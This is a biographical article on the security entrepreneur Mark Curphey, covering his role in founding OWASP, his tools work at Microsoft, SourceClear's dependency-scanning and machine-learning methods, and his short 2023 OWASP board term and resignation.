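# Mark Curphey's career: OWASP, SourceClear, Crash Override and AI

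## From network security to the founding of OWASP, 2000 to 2009

Mark Curphey is a British-born security practitioner and entrepreneur. In 2001 he started OWASP, a volunteer project that publishes free guides and tools for people who build and test software. OWASP stood for Open Web Application Security Project until February 2023, when "Worldwide" replaced "Web".

Application security is the work of finding, fixing and preventing weaknesses in software itself, rather than guarding the network around it. These weaknesses, called vulnerabilities, are flaws that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not intend. A firewall can block traffic to machines that outsiders shouldn't reach. But an online shop has to accept requests from strangers, and a request that exploits a mistake in the shop's code passes through the firewall along with legitimate orders.

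In 2000 most of the security industry still worked on networks and operating systems. OWASP's *A Guide to Building Secure Web Applications and Web Services* (2002) gives a practical reason in its foreword. Firms that assessed security relied on automated tools, and the few skilled people who wrote those tools had often learned their skills on a copy of Windows NT or Unix at home. A hobbyist could run Microsoft's web server in a bedroom, but "he can't have an online bookstore to play with". Web applications were also nearly all different, so a tool that looked for known holes in Windows was of little use for testing them.

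### From the City of London to Charles Schwab

Curphey worked in network security before he moved to application security. He took a master's degree in information security at Royal Holloway, University of London, as a mature student in the mid-1990s, according to the speaker biography in OWASP's *Community* (2011). In a short first-person biography for another conference, he says he specialised in cryptography. He then spent several years at investment banks in the City of London, where his projects included Windows NT security, single sign-on (one login for many systems) and public key infrastructure (the systems for issuing and checking digital certificates).

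In 2000 Curphey moved to Atlanta to run a consulting team at Internet Security Systems, which sold network scanners and similar products and later became part of IBM. His team carried out penetration tests, which are break-ins that the client has ordered. He gave the fullest account of what he saw there in an interview with Jim Manico for OWASP's *Podcast 31* (2009), recorded that June, when he was running a security tools team at Microsoft. He said most of the consultants were getting in through the client's applications. Because his employer specialized in network security, this puzzled him enough to change the direction of his work.

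Late that year he joined the brokerage Charles Schwab. All the longer accounts describe his work there as building a software security programme for a very large company, but sources differ slightly on his role. In the interview he described it first as running network security and later as being responsible for software security. Veracode's *Mark Curphey*, a company biography, gives his title as director of information security, while the OWASP PDX Podcast gives it as director of application security. None of these descriptions comes from Schwab.

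Schwab wrote most of its software in Java, with testers in Russia and developers in India, among other places. To handle that scale, Curphey kept the security team small and recruited "champions", developers who understood security and could promote it in their own groups. He still recommended this in 2009. He said that if he could spend money on only one thing, it would be educating skilled and motivated people.

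### How OWASP began

Curphey recalled that few people were talking about software security in 2000, and that many of those who were had something to sell. He moderated a mailing list on the subject, hosted by the security site SecurityFocus and soon renamed WebAppSec. According to an October 2022 article by ReversingLabs, a software security company that interviewed him, the list attracted experts but also vendors spreading "fear, uncertainty and doubt" to frighten customers into buying. Curphey wanted a neutral place to discuss software security.

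Curphey announced the project in a message now on OWASP's history page. Someone on the list had suggested an industry standard method for testing the security of web applications, and list members had asked Curphey to coordinate it. He wrote that, as he discussed the idea, it became clear that the project should also cover design, development and deployment. He had put up a "quick and dirty" website and was looking for volunteers, including translators and a webmaster. He also proposed an open licence, such as the GPL, so that companies could not present the results as their own.

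Curphey's 2009 account is slightly different. He said then that he had technically been the first to have the idea of writing a guide, and that he put it to a few acquaintances, including David Endler of the security firm iDefense and Steve Taylor. His 2001 message is better evidence, since he wrote it at the time and had no reason to give away credit. On that evidence, an unnamed list member had the initial idea, and Curphey contributed the wider plan, the website and the coordination.

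Curphey shares the credit for founding OWASP. "I was just one of a bunch of people", he told Manico, and the Application Security Podcast calls him "one of the creators". Groves, in *User:Dennis Groves*, a profile on OWASP's old wiki, recalls many hours on the phone and thousands of e-mails with Curphey before the announcement, and traces many of OWASP's values to his own. Jeff Williams, who later chaired the project, writes in *User:Jeff Williams* that he "helped found OWASP", although Curphey remembered Williams as arriving after the first phase. Curphey's title of founder dates from OWASP's early years. The first guide lists him as "Project Chair and Founder", and a fellow volunteer called him OWASP's founder on the mailing list in June 2003.

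Sources also disagree on the founding date. Reference works usually give 9 September 2001, but Curphey's announcement reached the list in the early hours of 24 September, US Central time, which was still late on the 23rd in California, where he lived. He mentioned no earlier starting date, but he already had a website and several volunteers, so some work must have come first. Among later biographies, SC Media's *Mark Curphey* gives 2002 and Veracode's gives 2001. The 2001 messages rule out 2002. That error may come from the date of the first guide, which appeared in 2002.

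A more formal launch followed on 25 November 2001. In *Announcement : The Open Web Application Security Project* (2001), Curphey introduced a technical committee of well-known specialists: Chris Wysopal, Greg Hoglund, Elias Levy and John Viega. Curphey and Viega would start Crash Override together two decades later. The announcement also criticised the market for application security reviews, in which customers had no agreed standard for telling a good review from a bad one. A customer might get a line-by-line reading of the code, or a consultant pressing "scan now" on a tool made for finding holes in operating systems.

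OWASP's first two projects addressed this. One would catalogue the basic components of attacks, because people kept describing the same flaw in different words, which made it seem new. The other would set out a method for testing, both with access to the source code ("white box") and from the outside ("black box"). Curphey also made a more radical proposal, that OWASP publish attacks in a form any tool could load. Commercial scanners bundled a program with a private store of knowledge about attacks, so vendors would then have to compete on the quality of the program alone. He thought the work would need funding, probably from government.

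The first guide appeared in June 2002, and OWASP (2002) advertised it as 80 pages with "no vendor marketing in sight". Much of its advice concerns input, meaning anything a user sends to the application. The safest strategy it describes is to accept only data of a known valid form, such as digits in a quantity field. Another is to block known bad data. OWASP also warned developers never to depend on checks that run in the user's browser, which an attacker controls. It suggested that customers use the guide to judge consultants' proposals too, but stated plainly that a reader could cover every item and still have serious vulnerabilities.

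Accounts differ on who wrote the guide. It lists Curphey, Endler, Taylor, William Hau and Tim Smith as its authors, followed by seven people whose work the team had drawn on. Dennis Groves is among the seven, but he describes himself as the guide's first author and editor. He may have led an early draft, but the published credits do not establish whether he did. Version 1.1 of *A Guide to Building Secure Web Applications* (Curphey, Endler and colleagues, 2002), issued in September, listed seventeen contributors, up from twelve.

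Curphey's part in the Top 10, OWASP's best-known publication, is harder to establish. The list of the most serious risks in web applications first came out in 2003. ReversingLabs reported that he was heavily involved in the first version, but in the acknowledgements of a later edition, OWASP thanked the company Aspect Security for initiating the list and leading it from the start. Both accounts can be true, but OWASP's makes it unsafe to credit Curphey with creating the Top 10.

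### Approval first, or an open wiki

OWASP grew faster than its volunteers could manage. By 2003 its static website was becoming outdated while they built a replacement, as Curphey explained in *OWASP Portal Beta Site and OWASP Update* (2003). He had also become worried about the uneven quality of contributions, which the project accepted from anyone. His remedy was a tighter publishing process with more rules.

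In July 2004, Curphey announced a new publishing system in *OWASP Web Site* (2004). Contributors could write pages in their browsers, "much like a Wiki", but each page needed approval before the system published it overnight. By then Curphey no longer chaired the project. He had written that May in *OWASP Updates* (2004) that Williams had taken over "a while back" and had set up the OWASP Foundation, the non-profit behind the project.

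Others wanted edits to appear immediately without approval, as on a true wiki, with readers correcting mistakes afterwards. Curphey expected this to make the quality problem ten times worse. Supporters of open editing won, and on 23 May 2006 OWASP (2006) announced a move to MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, "to encourage greater collaboration".

Three years later he told the OWASP podcast that he had been wrong. He said he had not understood wikis and had thought the plan was the exact opposite of what OWASP needed. People contributed without waiting for permission, the community checked and improved their work, and the project grew quickly. He gave the credit to Williams or to a colleague he called Dave. OWASP's own figures are consistent with that growth. By November 2006 it had passed two million page views and was serving about half a million a month. Those figures measure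 readership, not whether the articles improved, which had been his original worry. The evidence on quality is mainly his own later judgement, which is generous to the people who overruled him.

### Cross-site scripting and the argument about risk

Williams supplied one of the questions for the 2009 interview, asking why Curphey had at first thought cross-site scripting was a non-issue. Cross-site scripting is a web flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another user's browser as if it came from the trusted site. *The Unabridged History of Application Security* (Manico, 2022) traces the name to Microsoft engineers in 1999.

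Suppose a customer searches a shop's website for "boots" and the page shows "No results for boots", because the shop's program copies the search term into the page. An attacker can make a link to the same search page with a small script in place of "boots" and send it to a customer. When the customer clicks, the shop copies the script into the page, and the browser runs it because it came from the shop like the rest of the page. The script can then read the customer's login cookie, the token that identifies the customer to the shop, and send it to the attacker. Microsoft's *Cross-Site Scripting Security Exposure Executive Summary* explains that browsers use certain special characters to tell ordinary text from working parts of a page. The usual repair is to convert those characters before printing them, so that the browser displays the script as text.

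Schwab had this flaw at about the time Curphey arrived. In *Charles Schwab online trading various lame vulnerabilities* (2000), the programmer Jeffrey Baker showed that the company's trading site echoed form input without converting it. His sample link put a script in the stock symbol field that displayed the customer's login cookie. A small change would have sent the cookie to an attacker, who could then have traded as the customer. Baker told Schwab in August 2000 and went public in December, when the hole was still open. In *Schwab site vulnerable to hackers* (Wolverton, 2000), a Schwab spokesman called the danger a "very, very narrow possibility" and said that the full repair needed thorough testing. The company said in BetaNews' *Schwab Admits To A "Small" Security Hole* that nobody had broken into an account.

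Curphey said of the publicity that very few customers complained but a great many journalists called. He concluded that security people talked about what a flaw could do but not how often anyone exploited it, although risk depends on both.

Some evidence from the early 2000s supports him. On a security mailing list in January 2003, Smith (2003) wrote that he had looked for reports of cross-site scripting in real attacks and found none, even though it was the second most frequently reported vulnerability. Christey (2003), of the research organisation MITRE, replied that he had seen a few unsuccessful attempts. He also cautioned that companies tend to keep quiet about incidents, so a lack of reports is poor evidence that attacks weren't happening.

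Curphey's favourite illustration has the same difficulty. A volunteer on OWASP's new website accidentally published a file containing the password to its live database. The file stayed public for about three months while hostile researchers were searching the project for embarrassing flaws, and nobody seemed to notice. Curphey concluded that attackers leave many holes unused and that system owners have to bet on which ones matter. But this is only one case, and when he found the file, his first thought was that somebody might have been inside for months.

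Grossman (2007), in *Cross-Site Scripting Worms & Viruses*, described Samy, the first worm to spread through cross-site scripting, and credited it with a record for its first 24 hours. Sutton (2009), in *We Used To Laugh At XSS*, wrote that mocking the flaw had been fair in 2002 but no longer was. By 2009 Curphey accepted that attackers were exploiting cross-site scripting and that worms had appeared, and he said he had always understood its potential, but he did not withdraw the charge of hype. The worms did not refute his complaint that specialists gave the flaw too much attention. He argued that most application security specialists could explain every variant of cross-site scripting, but few could explain the message queues that might carry billions of dollars a day between a company's internal systems.

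### Why he stepped back

Curphey was impatient with lists of flaws and believed that security had to come from the way people build software. He called it "hogwash" when some vendors of web application firewalls, which filter traffic in front of a site, argued that the web held too many vulnerabilities for anyone to fix. He allowed that such filters could help as an extra layer, but said network specialists were applying old methods to software they did not understand. His counterexample was Microsoft, then his employer, which had trained its developers in security and, in his view, improved greatly.

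This was also his reason for leaving OWASP's daily work to others. He told the OWASP podcast that he had hoped for a forum of software developers with a secondary interest in security, but it had become "a forum for security people who have an interest in software". He cared about design patterns and architecture, while the members cared more about vulnerabilities and how to list them. Williams and others had given him the standard open source reply that anyone who wants a change should propose it and do the work, which he thought was fair. A conversation with Ward Cunningham, the inventor of the wiki, helped him accept that projects grow in their own direction and that people come and go. He still supported OWASP, and earlier in 2009 he had persuaded Microsoft to join.

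From the beginning, however, OWASP had been heading in the direction he regretted. In his September 2001 announcement, he promised the results to security professionals, security vendors and the consumers who buy from them, but did not list developers as a separate audience. The first tasks he set were to catalogue attacks and develop a method for testing. He raised the complaint again in 2022, as a candidate for OWASP's board.

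## Foundstone, Microsoft, SourceClear and Open Raven, 2003 to 2021

Curphey joined Foundstone in 2003 and was working there as a consultant when he told OWASP's members in May 2004 that Williams had taken over. The firm's main product was software that finds and ranks weaknesses across a company's machines, and it also sold consulting. In *Mark Curphey joins Microsoft's ACE Team*, a note he wrote for new colleagues, Curphey says he built Foundstone's software security team to take what he had learned at Schwab to its clients. His 2017 conference biography calls him an early employee, although Zawya (2004) dates the firm's founding to 1999, four years before he joined.

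In August 2004, Virus Bulletin reported in *McAfee to buy Foundstone* that McAfee had agreed to buy Foundstone for $86 million in cash. Curphey dates the sale to October. He stayed to run all of Foundstone's consulting and reported to McAfee's president. He left in November 2006 and moved back to Europe.

### Security tools at Microsoft

Curphey spent the break that followed, part of it in France, thinking about a product that clients had been requesting. He called it "ERP for Information Security". Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software lets a company run its orders, stock and accounts in one system, and he wanted something similar for a security department. Microsoft gave him a place to build it. He joined on 1 October 2007; the year comes from a link, dated 8 October 2007, to a colleague's announcement (techjunkie, 2007). He first headed European services for the ACE team, which reviewed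 the security of business applications for Microsoft and its customers.

By August 2008 he was managing the Connected Information Security Group, which he described in *Welcome to the CISG Blog* as about 35 developers, program managers and testers. Dennis Groves, his collaborator from OWASP's first days, was one of the program managers. The group built tools for Microsoft's security department and released some to the public. Its work on the management platform led to the public release of a development framework and a program called Risk Tracker in September 2009, according to Microsoft's list of the group's posts.

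Its best-known tool was CAT.NET, which Curphey released as a free preview on 15 December 2008. CAT.NET does static analysis, which means it examines a program without running it. According to Help Net Security's *Identify vulnerabilities with Microsoft's CAT.NET tool*, it reads the compiled program and traces how data moves through it. For example, user input that reaches a web page without being encoded is a sign of a cross-site scripting vulnerability.

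Microsoft released a test version of Anti-XSS 3.0, a library that does the converting, at the same time. A new plug-in could apply the conversion to an existing website without changing the site's code. In *Anti-XSS 3.0 Beta and CAT.NET Community Technology Preview now Live!*, Curphey said that in Microsoft's own tests this typically fixed between 50% and 90% of the cross-site scripting flaws in its internal applications, but could not prevent every type. The approach suited Curphey, who thought specialists spent too much time on this one flaw, because it removed many cases without their help. But he did not expect tools to solve everything, and complained to OWASP's podcast in 2009 that many people hoped to buy "a shiny red button" that would make the problem go away.

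CAT.NET did not last as a public product. Curphey announced a beta of version 2.0 in February 2010, in the last post he signed on the group's blog. A year later his colleague Frank Brisse wrote in *CAT.NET Update* that version 2.0 was running inside Microsoft but relied on features that Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming environment, had dropped before release. The training organisation SANS later wrote that CAT.NET never got past its first version, which is true only of finished public releases. SANS also dates the project to 2011, but the preview came out in 2008.

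Curphey then moved to the developer division to work on MSDN subscriptions, through which programmers paid for access to Microsoft's software. He announced a complete rewrite of the subscribers' website in *The New MSDN Subscriber Portal is Live!*. He signed his posts as product unit manager of the security group and later as group program manager for subscriptions, but his DevOps.com biography has the two titles the other way round. His posts are better evidence because he wrote them while he held the jobs.

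### A company for developers

Curphey founded SourceClear with Paul Ambrosini and Jason Nichols in a second attempt to reach the software developers he had hoped OWASP would attract. SourceClear (2015) said in a press release that it started in the fall of 2013 with $1.5 million from investors, while Curphey's 2017 biography says early 2014. The press did not report that first investment until June 2014. Work probably began in the fall of 2013, as the company said.

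SourceClear started in Seattle and later moved to San Francisco, with a second office in Singapore. In October 2015 it raised $10 million from Index Ventures, which led the round, and Storm Ventures. Xconomy's *SourceClear Lands $10,000,000 New Funding Round* (2015) reported that Curphey would use the money to support more programming languages. The release described the company's purpose as making security tools that fit how developers already work, and quoted him as wanting to build "security tools that developers love".

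The tools dealt with dependencies, which are pieces of software written by others, usually open source, that a program needs in order to run. Dependencies make up as much as 80% of a typical application, according to *The Dynamics of Software Composition Analysis* (Foo, Yeo and colleagues, 2019), which describes the product after Veracode had taken it over. They can also expose a company to attack. In 2017, attackers used a known flaw in Apache Struts, an open source web framework, to reach financial data that Equifax, the American credit bureau, held on 143 million people.

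### How software composition analysis works

Software composition analysis means listing a program's dependencies and checking them for known vulnerabilities and licence problems. The security check has four steps, which the following example illustrates using an imaginary online shop and invented numbers.

The tool first reads the shop's manifest, a file in which the programmers declare the libraries they use and the versions they accept. The shop declares four libraries, including one that prints invoices and one that resizes images. Those four need other libraries, which may need still others. The tool then resolves these indirect, or transitive, dependencies, which adds 16 libraries for a total of 20. One of the 16 is a font library that the invoice library uses and that the shop's programmers may never have heard of.

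In the third step, the tool looks up the 20 names and version numbers in a vulnerability database. The database might list versions 2.0 to 2.6 of the invoice library as vulnerable, and the shop uses 2.4. The image and font libraries also match entries. A simple tool would stop here and issue three warnings.

The fourth step is to check whether the shop can run the vulnerable code. The flaw in the image library is in a function that reads an old file format, and the shop never calls that function. But each time the shop prints an invoice, it runs the vulnerable code in the invoice library, which calls the vulnerable code in the font library. The warnings about the invoice and font libraries therefore deserve attention first.

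Curphey considered this last step essential. In a post listed on his Veracode author page, he wrote that merely linking to a vulnerable library doesn't make an application vulnerable, and he called the suggestion that it does "FUD", short for fear, uncertainty and doubt. This argument is similar to his earlier one about cross-site scripting but easier to test, because a tool can look for a path from the program to the flaw.

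### How SourceClear did it

Even the second step is difficult, because package managers, the programs that fetch libraries, follow different and often undocumented rules when two libraries require different versions of a third. Their results can also change as developers publish new versions. Foo and colleagues therefore ran the package manager and recorded its result. On 41 small test projects, this method found 398 dependencies, while reading the files alone found 131. However, the tool may have to build the whole project first, which takes time and is hard to automate.

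The fourth step used a call graph, a map of which functions in a program call which others. Building one for every library each time a customer changed some code would have taken too long, so SourceClear's researchers identified by hand the function at the root of each vulnerability, and software worked out in advance which of the library's entry points led to it. A scan then only had to map the customer's own code and check whether it called one of those entry points. The whole analysis took minutes on average.

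This shortcut missed some flaws because SourceClear computed the paths for one library at a time. In the imaginary shop, it would find the flaw in the invoice library, which the shop calls directly, but miss the one in the font library, which only another library calls. Foo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They addressed it by running the customer's own tests and recording every call, including calls between libraries.

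They tried the combination on four Java projects. The number of places from which the program could reach vulnerable code rose from 1 to 3,616 in one project and from 58 to 859 in another, and did not change in the other two. The results depend heavily on how thoroughly a project's tests exercise the code, and somebody has to configure the project so that the tests run. A path to vulnerable code also doesn't prove that an attacker can exploit it, since the program may never pass it dangerous input.

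In a survey of 400 developers that Veracode shared with Fortune in 2018, only 52% said they updated components when new vulnerabilities became known. One reason for delay is that a new version can break the program. The product compared the old and new versions of a library, checked whether the customer's code used anything that had changed, and proposed the upgrade with a warning about likely problems.

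### Was it the first?

Curphey described SourceClear in 2014 as the only company "on the planet" wholly dedicated to building security tools for software developers. This broad claim is about the company's customers and does not mean that it invented composition analysis. Black Duck Software had been selling scans for open source components since the early 2000s, at first mainly to find licence problems, and Sonatype was also in the business before SourceClear existed.

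When it announced the purchase, Veracode (2018) made the narrower claim that SourceClear could tell customers whether they were using the vulnerable part of a library, "something no other SCA solution can offer". That may have been true of products on sale in April 2018, but the idea was not exclusive to SourceClear. Two months later, *Beyond Metadata* (2018) described a similar check for Java programs. In its worked example, neither static analysis nor a test run can reach the vulnerable code on its own, so the method restarts the static analysis from whatever the tests executed. Foo and colleagues cite a closely related system and present only the hand-picked functions and the ready-made paths as new.

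### Finding vulnerabilities nobody had announced

A composition analysis tool can warn only about flaws in its database. Most vendors start from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue, which misses many flaws in open source software. Maintainers often fix a vulnerability without announcing it, but the fix still appears in the project's history as a commit, a change to the code with a short message from the programmer. There may also be a bug report.

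SourceClear used machine learning to look for these traces. Yaqin Zhou and Asankhaya Sharma, the company's head of research, published the method in 2017. According to Veracode's *Machine Learning at SourceClear*, the team collected every commit from about 2,000 popular projects and filtered out those whose messages showed no sign of relating to security. Researchers then labelled the remaining 12,000 or so by hand. Only 10.5% concerned a vulnerability, so a program could be almost 90% accurate without identifying any of them.

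The system first converted words into numbers using word2vec, a method that gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. The team trained it on more than three million commit messages instead of ordinary English, to capture programmers' vocabulary. The closest word to "xss", the abbreviation for cross-site scripting, was "vulnerability".

Several different classifiers then scored each message. The team divided the labelled data into equal parts, trained the classifiers on all but one part and used them to score the remaining part, repeating this until every message had a set of scores. A final model learned how much weight to give each classifier and combined their scores into a probability. Human researchers reviewed anything above a set threshold before it entered the database.

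Sharma (2018) reported in a conference talk, *COMMSEC*, that the system found 349 undisclosed vulnerabilities in just over three months of regular use. Of the items it flagged, 83% were real (a precision of 0.83), and it caught 74% of the real ones (a recall of 0.74). Veracode credits the models with finding every undisclosed vulnerability in its database for the programming language Go, where these made up 78% of the total.

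A later paper by the same group, *A Machine Learning Approach for Vulnerability Curation* (Chen, Santosa and colleagues, 2020), reports weaker results for commits. It puts the precision of the 2017 method at 0.34 for a recall of 0.72, so about two in three of the commits the method flagged were false alarms. The two sets of results come from different data. Recall in daily use is also hard to establish. Once the models were running, the researchers reviewed only what the models had flagged, so a vulnerability the models missed could easily go undetected.

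Chen and colleagues doubled the precision to 0.69 at the same recall. They gave the models more information, including the changed code and the programmer's user name, and used the existing models to label a large store of unreviewed data for training new ones. At one point, they found that the models were marking almost any item dated 2019 as a vulnerability, and that changing the year to 2017 or 2018 usually reversed the prediction, so they removed dates from the data.

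Zhou moved to Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and, with Siow and other colleagues, built another system for spotting security repairs in commits, described in *SPI* (2021). More recently, Cui, Wu and colleagues combined small language models with large ones, the kind behind today's chatbots, for the same task, partly to cope with poorly written commit messages.

### The sale, Veracode and Open Raven

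CA Technologies, a large business software company, bought SourceClear for an undisclosed price. Hackett (2018) broke the news on 9 April 2018 in *CA Technologies Is Buying a Startup to Bolster App Security*. CA placed SourceClear in Veracode, an application security firm it had bought a year earlier for $614 million. Some accounts name Veracode as the buyer because it announced the deal as "our acquisition".

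On 5 November 2018, Broadcom completed its purchase of CA, and the private equity firm Thoma Bravo agreed to buy Veracode from Broadcom for $950 million, eWeek reported in *Thoma Bravo Expands Cyber-Security Portfolio With Veracode Purchase* (2018). SourceClear's technology stayed with Veracode. Veracode already had a composition analysis product at the time of the SourceClear deal, but its general manager, Sam King, told Hackett that buying SourceClear was a faster way to add features than developing them.

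Curphey became Veracode's vice president of strategy, where he helped set product plans and ran a programme for new ideas in application security. In November 2018 Curphey, who had built a company on selling security to developers, wrote on Veracode's blog that developers were in the best position to secure code, but that security was often not one of their priorities. He later discussed what had and hadn't worked at SourceClear in the Security Voices interview *AppSec Expert & OWASP Founder Mark Curphey*.

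That same week, the OWASP PDX Podcast introduced him as co-founder of a new venture, Open Raven, which he had started with Dave Cole in 2019 to help companies locate and classify their sensitive data. Large organisations lose track of where they keep data such as customer records and card numbers, because employees constantly copy files and set up new storage. Software for finding sensitive data typically lists the places where a company stores data, then searches the contents for recognisable patterns, such as the fixed format of a card number.

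Curphey had already worked on this problem at Microsoft, where one of his team's projects in 2009 was a set of tools that searched shared folders and mailboxes for sensitive data that people might be "accidentally, nudge nudge" keeping there.

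## The return to OWASP and the resignation, 2022 to 2024

Curphey had been out of OWASP's leadership for more than 18 years when he stood for its board in autumn 2022. Members could not call a referendum, so he saw a seat on the board as the only way to push through large changes. He published a manifesto and told ReversingLabs that he was "asking for a mandate for change". Security Boulevard's reprint of the ReversingLabs article, *OWASP at a crossroads* (2022), is the fullest account of what he proposed.

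### The manifesto

Curphey argued that OWASP had not kept up with how people build software. In 2001 it focused on websites. By 2022 developers were assembling programs largely from open source parts, running them on cloud servers and releasing changes through automated steps. They needed tools and precise instructions they could add to those steps, and he thought OWASP offered too few of either. He blamed bureaucracy and a habit of "trying to keep everyone happy".

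The criticism was too broad. OWASP already hosted Dependency-Track, a composition analysis tool, and CycloneDX, a standard format for listing a program's components. Steve Springett, who built up CycloneDX, said in The Application Security Podcast's *OWASP Board of Directors Debate*, recorded for the 2023 election, that more than 200 tools supported the format. But he also said that OWASP's projects were in "dire need of funding" and that applying for it was so complicated that most never did.

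Curphey put culture first because he expected OWASP's bureaucracy to block everything else. He still wanted more developers in OWASP, along with technical specialists who had stayed away, and he wanted it to be open about vendors' role. OWASP called itself vendor-neutral, but he said that vendors' employees ran some local chapters and that one recent meeting had been little more than a series of sales pitches.

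He wanted to replace OWASP's funding model with that of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and many other shared software projects, largely with money from big companies. His example was the response to Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. By Curphey's account, Jim Zemlin, the foundation's executive director, raised $6 million in 48 hours for the OpenSSL team to fix the problem. More recently, in May 2022, the OpenSSF (2022), the Linux Foundation's open source security group, announced that six companies had pledged more than $30 million towards its security plan. Curphey said Zemlin had offered to help him raise money for OWASP.

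OWASP operated on a much smaller scale. It earned about $1.2 million in the first nine months of 2022, according to its *October 2022 Agenda/Minutes* (2022). Events brought in $449,000, corporate memberships $417,000, individual memberships $216,000 and donations $121,000.

The manifesto also called for a chief product officer, with a team to cut down what Curphey called "hundreds and hundreds" of projects and tidy a confusing website. In a software company, a chief product officer decides which products deserve staff and which to drop, but OWASP's volunteers had mostly started whatever projects they wanted. The proposal was a partial return to the central control Curphey had defended in 2004 and disowned in 2009, although choosing which projects to fund gives less control than approving every page.

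He wanted OWASP to do technical work on programming languages, analysing software as it runs, debugging and automating security checks. He was bluntest about static analysis, the technique behind his old team's CAT.NET, saying that OWASP did not have "a credible SAST project" (static application security testing). He also wanted to change the "Web" in OWASP's name to "Worldwide" and update its mission to match.

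OWASP (2022) reported that Curphey came first of six candidates for three open seats, with 664 votes. That was 25.1% of all votes cast, but members could evidently vote for more than one person. If the published total of 1,047 is the number of people who voted, about 63% of them chose him. It is less clear whether they wanted upheaval, because at least 261 of them must also have voted for Bil Corry, a sitting director who came second with 644 votes.

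### The open letter

Curphey's board term began on 1 January 2023. In February he and another director, Glenn ten Cate, signed an open letter to the board. The other signatories included the team behind ZAP, OWASP's free web scanner. According to the opening of a CSO Online article, reposted by CISO2CISO, "dozens" of members, contributors and supporters signed. The signatories questioned whether OWASP was still viable given the modern internet, security industry and ways of building software.

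OWASP's *February 2023 Public Board / Leaders' Meeting* (2023) lists the letter's five requests:

- a public community plan that ranks the most important projects and shows how OWASP will fund them, with the OpenSSF's plan as an example
- a governance structure that gives companies, governments, major sponsors and technology providers more of a role while keeping OWASP independent of vendors
- funding of probably $5 million to $10 million a year for the signatories' own projects, to pay developers, community managers and other staff
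- better infrastructure and services, so that project leaders can concentrate on their projects
- active management of projects and local chapters, including mentoring and better tools

The third request was for three to six times OWASP's income at its 2022 rate. OWASP did have $2.1 million in cash, up almost 80% in a year, which its finance report called "a fantastic achievement" in a pandemic year. But the same report showed that it had spent about $40,000 less on projects than it had budgeted, even excluding a grant that never arrived. In Security Boulevard's *Is a Project Exodus From OWASP Looming?*, Robert Klentzeris, an application security engineer, similarly contrasted cash of nearly $3 million with only $5,368 of income for "flagship" projects.

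According to Klentzeris, the signatories gave the board 30 days to reply with a plan and warned that they might otherwise set up a community better suited to their needs.

### How OWASP responded

The board had put closer work with the OpenSSF on its agenda in October 2022, before the election result was known. When it met in Dublin on 15 February 2023, it invited Curphey and ten Cate to lead a discussion of practical ways to meet the letter's five requests. An open session followed, in which project and chapter leaders could question the directors.

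At the Dublin meeting, the board also voted 6–0 to replace "Web" with "Worldwide" in OWASP's name. Curphey sponsored the motion and Avi Douglen seconded it, but the minutes do not list Curphey among the directors present or voting.

On 23 February 2023 the directors considered appointing some board members instead of electing them all, according to OWASP's *February 2023 Continuing Strategy Meeting* (2023). One option was to follow the OpenSSF, which gives board seats to large donors. A more modest option was to let the executive director name up to two advisers with professional board experience.

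The donor seats conflicted with the letter's request for independence from vendors, because companies that give millions usually want a say in how the money is spent. Springett later argued against copying the Linux Foundation. He said everyone had an equal say at OWASP, whether they gave nothing or billions, but not at the Linux Foundation, where he thought the funded projects took too narrow a view. He wanted OWASP to raise far more money "without losing our soul", starting with a professional grant writer. Another critic, whose post survives in a short summary on FAUN.dev, *The (de)Evolution of OWASP*, argued that central management would weaken what OWASP did best, finding new talent and letting solutions come from the grass roots.

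Andrew van der Stock, OWASP's executive director, replied to the letter in early March. According to Klentzeris, van der Stock wrote that OWASP had reformed how it funded projects and had spent twice as much on them as on chapters in 2022. He mostly promised more to come on governance, project management and the community plan. Klentzeris thought the reply left "a lot to be desired". Curphey proposed four options. The only one he considered a "win-win" was an independent, centrally organised and properly funded community that would build open source security tools of commercial quality.

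### The resignation

Curphey resigned on 16 March, two and a half months into a two-year term. According to OWASP's *March 2023 Videoconference* (2023), he first asked the board to clarify its intended structure, and Grant Ongers, the chair, went through the options. Curphey then asked each director what had to change before OWASP could respond to the open letter. The minutes do not record their answers, only that "he then resigned his position on the board".

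They do not give Curphey's reasons either. Sam Stepanyan, who led OWASP's London chapter, said in the 2023 debate that Curphey had complained the board talked only about its travel policy. His account is second-hand, and the minutes from February and March show directors discussing structure, strategy and the letter. They also show directors carrying topics over from one meeting to the next. Plans for fundraising and for projects were on the list of items held over on 23 February, and were still on it the day Curphey left.

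Another strategy session, planned for 17 March, did not go ahead. OWASP attributed the lack of a quorum to Curphey's resignation, but one departure from a board of seven does not explain why Ongers was the only director listed as present.

The remaining directors worked slowly on the issues the letter had raised. At the end of March they planned to discuss their response and the results of an audit of projects. In April they considered a request for $800,000 over four years from the volunteers behind SAMM, a framework that organisations use to assess their own security practices. They discussed how to fund such requests within OWASP's budget and without losing its neutrality, and two directors took on follow-up meetings. In May the board gave the rest of Curphey's term to Louis Griffith, who had come fourth in the election. By June, OWASP's *Board Summary* (2023) was warning of a need to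 "constrain expenses and boost income", partly through fundraising and more corporate support.

Ten Cate had stayed on to work on the funding problem, but left in August after a dispute with other directors over conflicts of interest. He wrote that the board had never produced an answer for the projects. Ongers (2023), in *Vote of no confidence*, replied that this was "not entirely true". He accepted that OWASP had not found the money to employ developers full-time, but said it had helped other projects reach their goals by other means.

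In the debate that autumn Douglen, by then vice-chair, conceded that OWASP had had no intentional strategy until a recent board summit. He said the summit had produced its first, with explicit plans to raise money, direct it to projects and concentrate on fewer of them. Stepanyan said he had yet to see OWASP address the letter in public. OWASP now employs a director of open source projects and programmes, the nearest it has come to the chief product officer Curphey wanted. The director's job includes finding "sustainable funding mechanisms".

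### What happened to ZAP

ZAP, short for Zed Attack Proxy, tests a running website by sending it requests an attacker might send and examining the responses. Simon Bennetts launched it in 2010 and soon brought it to OWASP. On 1 August 2023, ZAP (2023) announced that it was leaving OWASP for the Software Security Project, a new Linux Foundation initiative that did not yet have a charter. The initiative resembled the independent, centrally funded community that Curphey had recommended that spring.

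Bennetts wrote that he had never regretted joining OWASP, whose conferences and chapters had made ZAP known around the world. But OWASP had "struggled to support and invest in projects, especially big projects", and ZAP was competing with heavily funded commercial products. His team had first raised the idea of leaving in 2015, so the problem predated Curphey's campaign. With the Software Security Project's support, two people, Bennetts and his colleague Ricardo Pereira, could work on ZAP full-time for the first time.

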